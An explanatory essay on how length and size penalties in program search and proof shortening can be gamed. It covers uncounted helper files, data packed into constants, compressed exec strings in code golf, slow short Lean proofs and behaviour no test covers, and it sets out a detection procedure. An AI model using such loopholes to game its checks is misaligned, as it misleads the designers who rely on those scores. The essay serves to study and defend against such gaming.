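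The result is different for a search that chooses from a finite list of programs. Skalse and colleagues also proved that a finite set of policies always has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction, that the policies' visit counts (how often each action occurs in each situation) must not all lie on one line. But this doesn't mean that length is an unhackable proxy. Shortening the names in the averaging function reduced it from 59 characters to 35 and probably made it harder to read, so character count is hackable for anyone who wants readable code.

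The theorem is no reason to abandon length measures. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition leaves out how likely the search is to find the bad pair and how much worse the result would be. Those are empirical questions whose answers depend on which loopholes exist.

### Code moved out of the count

If a size measure ignores some of the code, the search can improve its score by moving code into the ignored part. In an invented example, a program has 400 tokens, and the search can also write to a helper file that the score doesn't count. Moving 300 tokens into that file and adding 10 tokens of calls reduces the measured size to 110 but raises the total to at least 410.

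*Software Libraries and Their Reuse* compares the shortest programs in two description systems, a language alone and a language plus a library. The second system doesn't count the library's length, which is hard to justify when the search wrote the library, unless many programs use it. So it matters whether machine-written libraries get reused.

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems designed to reuse what they learn. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs for Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean, and stores lemmas for later problems. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas. In the logs of its successful final attempts, only 1,233 of these appeared in the prompts, exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. If we count any lemma whose name recurred, to allow for small edits, the number reused rises to six.

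The other system, TroVE, writes Python functions to answer questions from the MATH benchmark. When the researchers ran it again, its final libraries held 15 functions. Two of these contributed to correct answers after their first use, three times in total across 3,201 questions.

They then removed the opportunity for reuse. Without sharing between problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer on a sample of 12, with 50 attempts per problem and two trials. TroVE normally generates 15 solutions per question, five of which must import something from the library. Replacing those five with solutions that ignored the library improved accuracy on three of the four subjects tested, significantly on two. On number problems, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

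The sample for LEGO-Prover was small, but Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) later tested the system with newer models in *LLM Library Learning Fails*. They found no word-for-word reuse in any of LEGO-Prover's successful proofs. They also compared it with a simpler prover that has no library, using OpenAI's o3-mini on a tenth of the miniF2F test set. When both had 50 attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 27.8% of problems and the simpler prover solved 19.4%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about 14 times as much computation, and with computation held equal, LEGO-Prover solved 15.3%.

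This result shows that a library can grow to thousands of entries with almost no reuse, even when reuse is the stated purpose, and that measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. A score that leaves out library code would reward such a library. Neither system was selecting for small programs, however, so this is not a documented case of gaming a size measure. The researchers also suspect that the MATH questions are too varied for reuse to help much, so the result may be weak evidence about more uniform tasks.

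Kovačič and colleagues chose groups of similar programs and included the library's bits in the total size. Their library functions were used about five times each on average, but 38% were used only once. Because their system compares whole rewrites, a single-use function can stay in the library if the rest of the rewrite is short enough.

Three measurements expose this route: the program's size with the helpers left out, with each helper counted once, and with every call replaced by the helper's code. If the last two figures are nearly equal, little code is being reused. Only code that the search wrote needs expanding, because expanding an established library such as mathlib would add enough code to hide every other difference.

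### Data hidden in constants

A size measure can also miss data stored in a constant. In symbolic regression, a node count usually treats a constant as one node however many digits it has. The invented formula `c // 10**x % 10` returns one digit of the whole number $c$, counting from the right. With $c = 31415$, the values for $x$ from 0 to 4 are 5, 1, 4, 1 and 3. The formula still has only 7 nodes if $c$ holds a thousand one-digit data points, although storing that constant takes about 3,300 bits.

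*Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) shows that a smooth formula made of a few standard functions can fit any data set, to any accuracy, with a single adjustable constant. Boué built the formula deliberately, so this proves that the loophole exists, but not that a search would find it. An ordinary floating-point number holds only about 16 digits, which limits how much data each constant can store. Rounding the constants to three or four digits and scoring the formula again tests for this kind of storage. A genuine law usually loses a little accuracy, while a formula that stores the data in its constants stops working.

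Counting the data toward the size is a more direct fix. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a system that solves grid puzzles by looking for short programs that print them. The values hard-coded into a program make up most of its length, so the system counts those and ignores the fixed template around them. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest limited each entry to 16 megabytes, and Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?* states that entries could use training data during evaluation only if that data fit within the limit.

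Rules like these still need enforcing. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says that "rule-bending" was one of the things that impressed the organisers about the more than 2,000 submissions, and that coding agents made entries harder to review and score.

### Denser notation

The clearest examples of dense notation come from code golf, in which people compete to write the shortest program. The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship used 400 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark, and a correct program of $L$ bytes scored

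$$\max(1,\; 2500 - L).$$

*Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop* (2025) describes the 19th-place team's system. A language model proposes programs, and the system tests them and keeps the shortest correct one. The prompt tells the model to ignore efficiency and readability. In one puzzle, the task is to draw a column for each colour in a grid, from most common to least. The paper shows a 168-byte solution and a 111-byte one, a reduction of 34%. Measured in language tokens, the reduction is only 5%, from 78 to 74, because the shorter program mainly uses shorter words and fewer spaces.

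The fourth-placed team went further. Kohei, Jokrasa and THUNDER THUNDER (2025), in *Parallel Sampling & Rule-based Prompt Generation for Code Golf*, asked a model for code that compresses well, because Python can unpack and run a compressed program:

```python
import zlib
exec(zlib.decompress(b'...'))
```

Counting tokens instead of bytes would make this loophole worse. The compressed text is a single string, which counts as one token, so the whole program has 11 tokens however much code it contains. Whichever unit it counts, the verifier has to unpack the code first or reject programs that run text as code.

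These teams followed the rules, and byte count was the stated objective. But NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship* says the contest was held because there were too few reference programs for the puzzles, and a compressed string is a poor reference for someone who wants to study how a puzzle works.

A simple defence is to minify every candidate before measuring it, by automatically shortening names and removing unnecessary spaces, and to store the original for people to read. The 19th-placed team did this, so the model gained little by minifying the code itself. In a system meant to produce readable code, the same step would remove most of the reward for cryptic names. Another option is to compress every candidate first. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) measures programs after compressing them with gzip, a standard compression tool. Putting already compressed text inside a program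 then gains little, because compressing it again saves almost nothing.

### Cost moved into running time

Here is an invented pair of functions for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two:

```python
def f(n):
    return n if n < 2 else f(n-1) + f(n-2)

def g(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

The first has 26 tokens and the second 32. For $n = 10$, the first makes 177 function calls, too few to cause a noticeable delay. For $n = 30$, it makes about 2.7 million, while the second runs its loop 30 times. Some readers would find the first clearer, so it could be a sensible choice for a textbook. It would be a bad choice for anyone who wanted short code because they assumed it would run faster.

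The best evidence comes from Lean, where some machine-shortened proofs took many times longer to check. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between a proof's length and its compilation time, which they attribute to short tactics that trigger a lot of computation. Their system uses a language model with a bank of 9,237 rewriting strategies, each labelled with the median speed-up it produced on example proofs. To reduce compilation time, a user can rank suitable strategies by that speed-up instead of choosing only by similarity to the proof. They report reductions of over 70% in length on competition proofs and up to 60% in compilation time. Short proofs can therefore also be fast, but checking this requires measuring compilation time as well as length.

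Recording time and memory on inputs larger than those in the tests can show whether the size measure is being gamed. A time limit in the verifier also rules out the worst cases, but it has side effects. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds during training. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because it rejected even fairly simple proofs and left too few successes to learn from. Limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30 seconds. The paper's explanation is that they steer training towards concise, efficient proofs. If so, a time limit also puts pressure on size.

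The measuring software can also be faulty. A 2026 contest penalizes programs for the arithmetic they perform, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* lists corrections to how that arithmetic is counted. The software had undercounted the arithmetic needed to solve batches of linear equations and had assigned negative counts to some empty operations. Participants reported several of the faults, but selecting programs for low counts would not lead a search to report them.

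### Behaviour that no test covers

The two solutions to the colour-counting puzzle also illustrate lost behaviour. They pass the same tests but can break ties between equally common colours differently. Given a single row containing colours 1 and 2 equally often, the 168-byte program returns 1 followed by 2, and the 111-byte program returns 2 followed by 1.

No test reveals this, because the program that generates the test grids discards any grid in which two colours are equally common. The difference doesn't matter for the puzzle, but the order of tied entries might matter a great deal in a payroll system, and a search with the same gap in its tests would still keep the shorter program.

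Fresh cases from the same generator wouldn't help either. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes the generator behind the contest, which can produce unlimited new grids. That makes memorising answers impractical, and the paper notes that hard-coded solutions would also be far too long to compete. But every new grid obeys the same restriction on ties. A better check is to run the original and shortened programs on the same inputs from a different source, including empty, tied and malformed ones. No one needs to know the right answers, since any disagreement marks a case worth inspecting.

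*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between coding agents' scores on visible validation tests and how well their programs really do. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution has under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). Because the line counts measure task size, the result doesn't show that longer programs cause hacking or that shortening them would prevent it. It suggests that visible tests are a weaker safeguard on large tasks, where shortening a program could also remove more behaviour.

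### Retreat to a trivial program

A strong length penalty or unprotected Pareto selection can fill a population with tiny programs, and an unbalanced test suite makes this harder to notice. Suppose 90 of 100 tests expect the answer "no". A one-node program that always answers "no" passes 90, and a 40-node program passes 98. With a penalty of 0.25 tests per node, the one-node program scores 89.75 and the 40-node program scores 88. The one-node program might look like a success if it were reported as "90% correct with one node".

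To check for gaming, researchers can score a few trivial programs before the run and compare every result with them. It also helps to average the success rate on "yes" cases with the success rate on "no" cases. A program that always answers "no" then scores 50%, since it gets every "no" case right and every "yes" case wrong.

### Is a penalty worse than no penalty?

The argument against a size penalty is that it rewards all of these tricks. Without one, moving code into compressed strings or uncounted helper files would not improve the score. A penalty also makes small size less reliable as evidence that a problem has a simple solution. A 40-node program suggests a simple solution if the search ignored length, but if the search favoured short programs, the program could be small because it exploits a loophole.

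If the score leaves out size, the search can produce programs of any length. In EvoTrace's mathematics runs, program length grew by about a third. Instructions alone may not prevent this growth. Kovačič and colleagues asked coding agents to refactor several software repositories around a shared library, and in the results they list, the new code took 120% to 910% as many bits as the original.

They also report a rough comparison on competition programs. OpenAI's Codex agent, using o4-mini, reduced the code to 83% of its original bits, with 74% of tests passing. Their own system, which uses the same model and keeps the smallest rewrite that loses no tests, reduced it to 53%, with 91% passing. The two methods differ in other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to selecting for size, but evidently a system can select for size without failing more tests.

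The theorem on hackable rewards isn't an argument for or against adding a size measure, because a score based only on correctness is also a proxy for "correct and readable". Such a score ranks a tangled program that passes 92 tests above a clear one that passes 90, even if the designer would give up the two tests for the clearer program.

There is little evidence on how often size measures get gamed. It includes measured slowdowns in Lean, code contests where the only goal was a low byte count, and a deliberately constructed case in symbolic regression. The library studies didn't select on size. None of this work varied the size penalty while tracking readability, speed and hidden tests together. When people have to read the output, a mild penalty with outside checks still seems better than none, because bloat is common and most of the loopholes above are easy to detect. A strong penalty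 could easily do more harm than good if the test suite is thin and nobody inspects the results.

### How much each scheme can lose

With a length penalty, a smaller program $x$ can beat a better-scoring program $y$ only if

$$f(y) - f(x) < c\,\bigl(\ell(y) - \ell(x)\bigr).$$

A change that improves the combined score must lose fewer tests than the coefficient times the measured saving in nodes. At 0.05 tests per node, a change that removes 160 nodes must lose fewer than 8 tests. But if the search moves those nodes to an uncounted file, it can lose nearly 8 tests without making the program any smaller.

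Using size only to break ties removes that risk, because a trivial program can then win only if it ties for the best score among the candidates compared. With an exact verifier, choosing the smaller candidate can worsen only properties that nobody scored, such as clear names or running time. When the verifier is a test suite, those unscored properties include all the behaviour that the tests miss.

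FunSearch's sampling rule also limits the harm from gaming the size measure, because its preference for short programs is mild and doesn't affect the final choice of program. A Pareto front may contain gamed programs, but it also keeps larger, more accurate ones for comparison.

Shortening a finished proof or program in a separate stage is the easiest scheme to repair, because the designer still has the original and can reject any rewrite that runs more slowly or gives a different result on some input. A measure used to reject rewrites becomes part of the selection, so it can no longer serve as an independent check.

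### A test procedure

The following procedure combines several of these checks:

1. Choose two or three measures that will play no part in selection, such as node count, running time and memory.
2. Run the search several times at each of at least three pressure settings, including zero.
3. Score the final programs on hidden cases, some of them from a different source than the visible tests.
4. Count the search's own helper code once, then again with every call expanded.
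5. Give people a sample of programs from each setting, in random order and without the settings, and ask them to predict the output for given inputs.

Predictions are better than ratings in the last step, because a short program can look simple without being easy to follow.

All the numbers in this worked example are invented. The search selects programs by the number of characters in the main file and is also allowed to write a helper file that isn't counted. Low pressure is 1 test per 2,000 characters, and high pressure is 1 test per 200. The first seven rows are medians of ten runs. In the last row, readers make four predictions for each of five programs.

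| Measure | No pressure | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in main file (selected) | 2,400 | 1,350 | 700 |
| Nodes in main file | 600 | 330 | 200 |
| Nodes, each helper counted once | 600 | 390 | 460 |
| Nodes, every call expanded | 600 | 450 | 445 |
| Running time in seconds | 2.0 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Visible tests passed, of 100 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
| Hidden tests passed, of 200 | 186 | 186 | 164 |
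| Correct predictions, of 20 | 11 | 15 | 8 |

Low pressure seems to have made the programs simpler. They are smaller by every size measure, equally accurate on hidden cases and no slower. Expanding the helpers adds 60 nodes, so the programs do reuse some of them. Readers made 15 correct predictions, up from 11, but with only 20 predictions per setting, the difference could easily be chance.

At high pressure, the character count again falls by almost half, while the expanded size hardly changes. The code has moved into the helper file. Expanding the calls now makes the programs slightly smaller, which happens when most of the helper code is used only once. The programs also take more than three times as long to run.

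Losing one visible test is an accepted trade-off, because at this coefficient saving 650 characters could justify losing up to three. The loss of 22 hidden tests, or 11 percentage points, was not part of that trade-off, because the score doesn't include hidden tests. The designer should look at which hidden tests failed, since they may share a feature that the visible tests lack.

The designer could sensibly keep the low setting, include the helper file in the count, and add tests for whatever the hidden cases revealed. Once the designer has used those cases to change the search, they are no longer hidden, so the next round needs new hidden cases.
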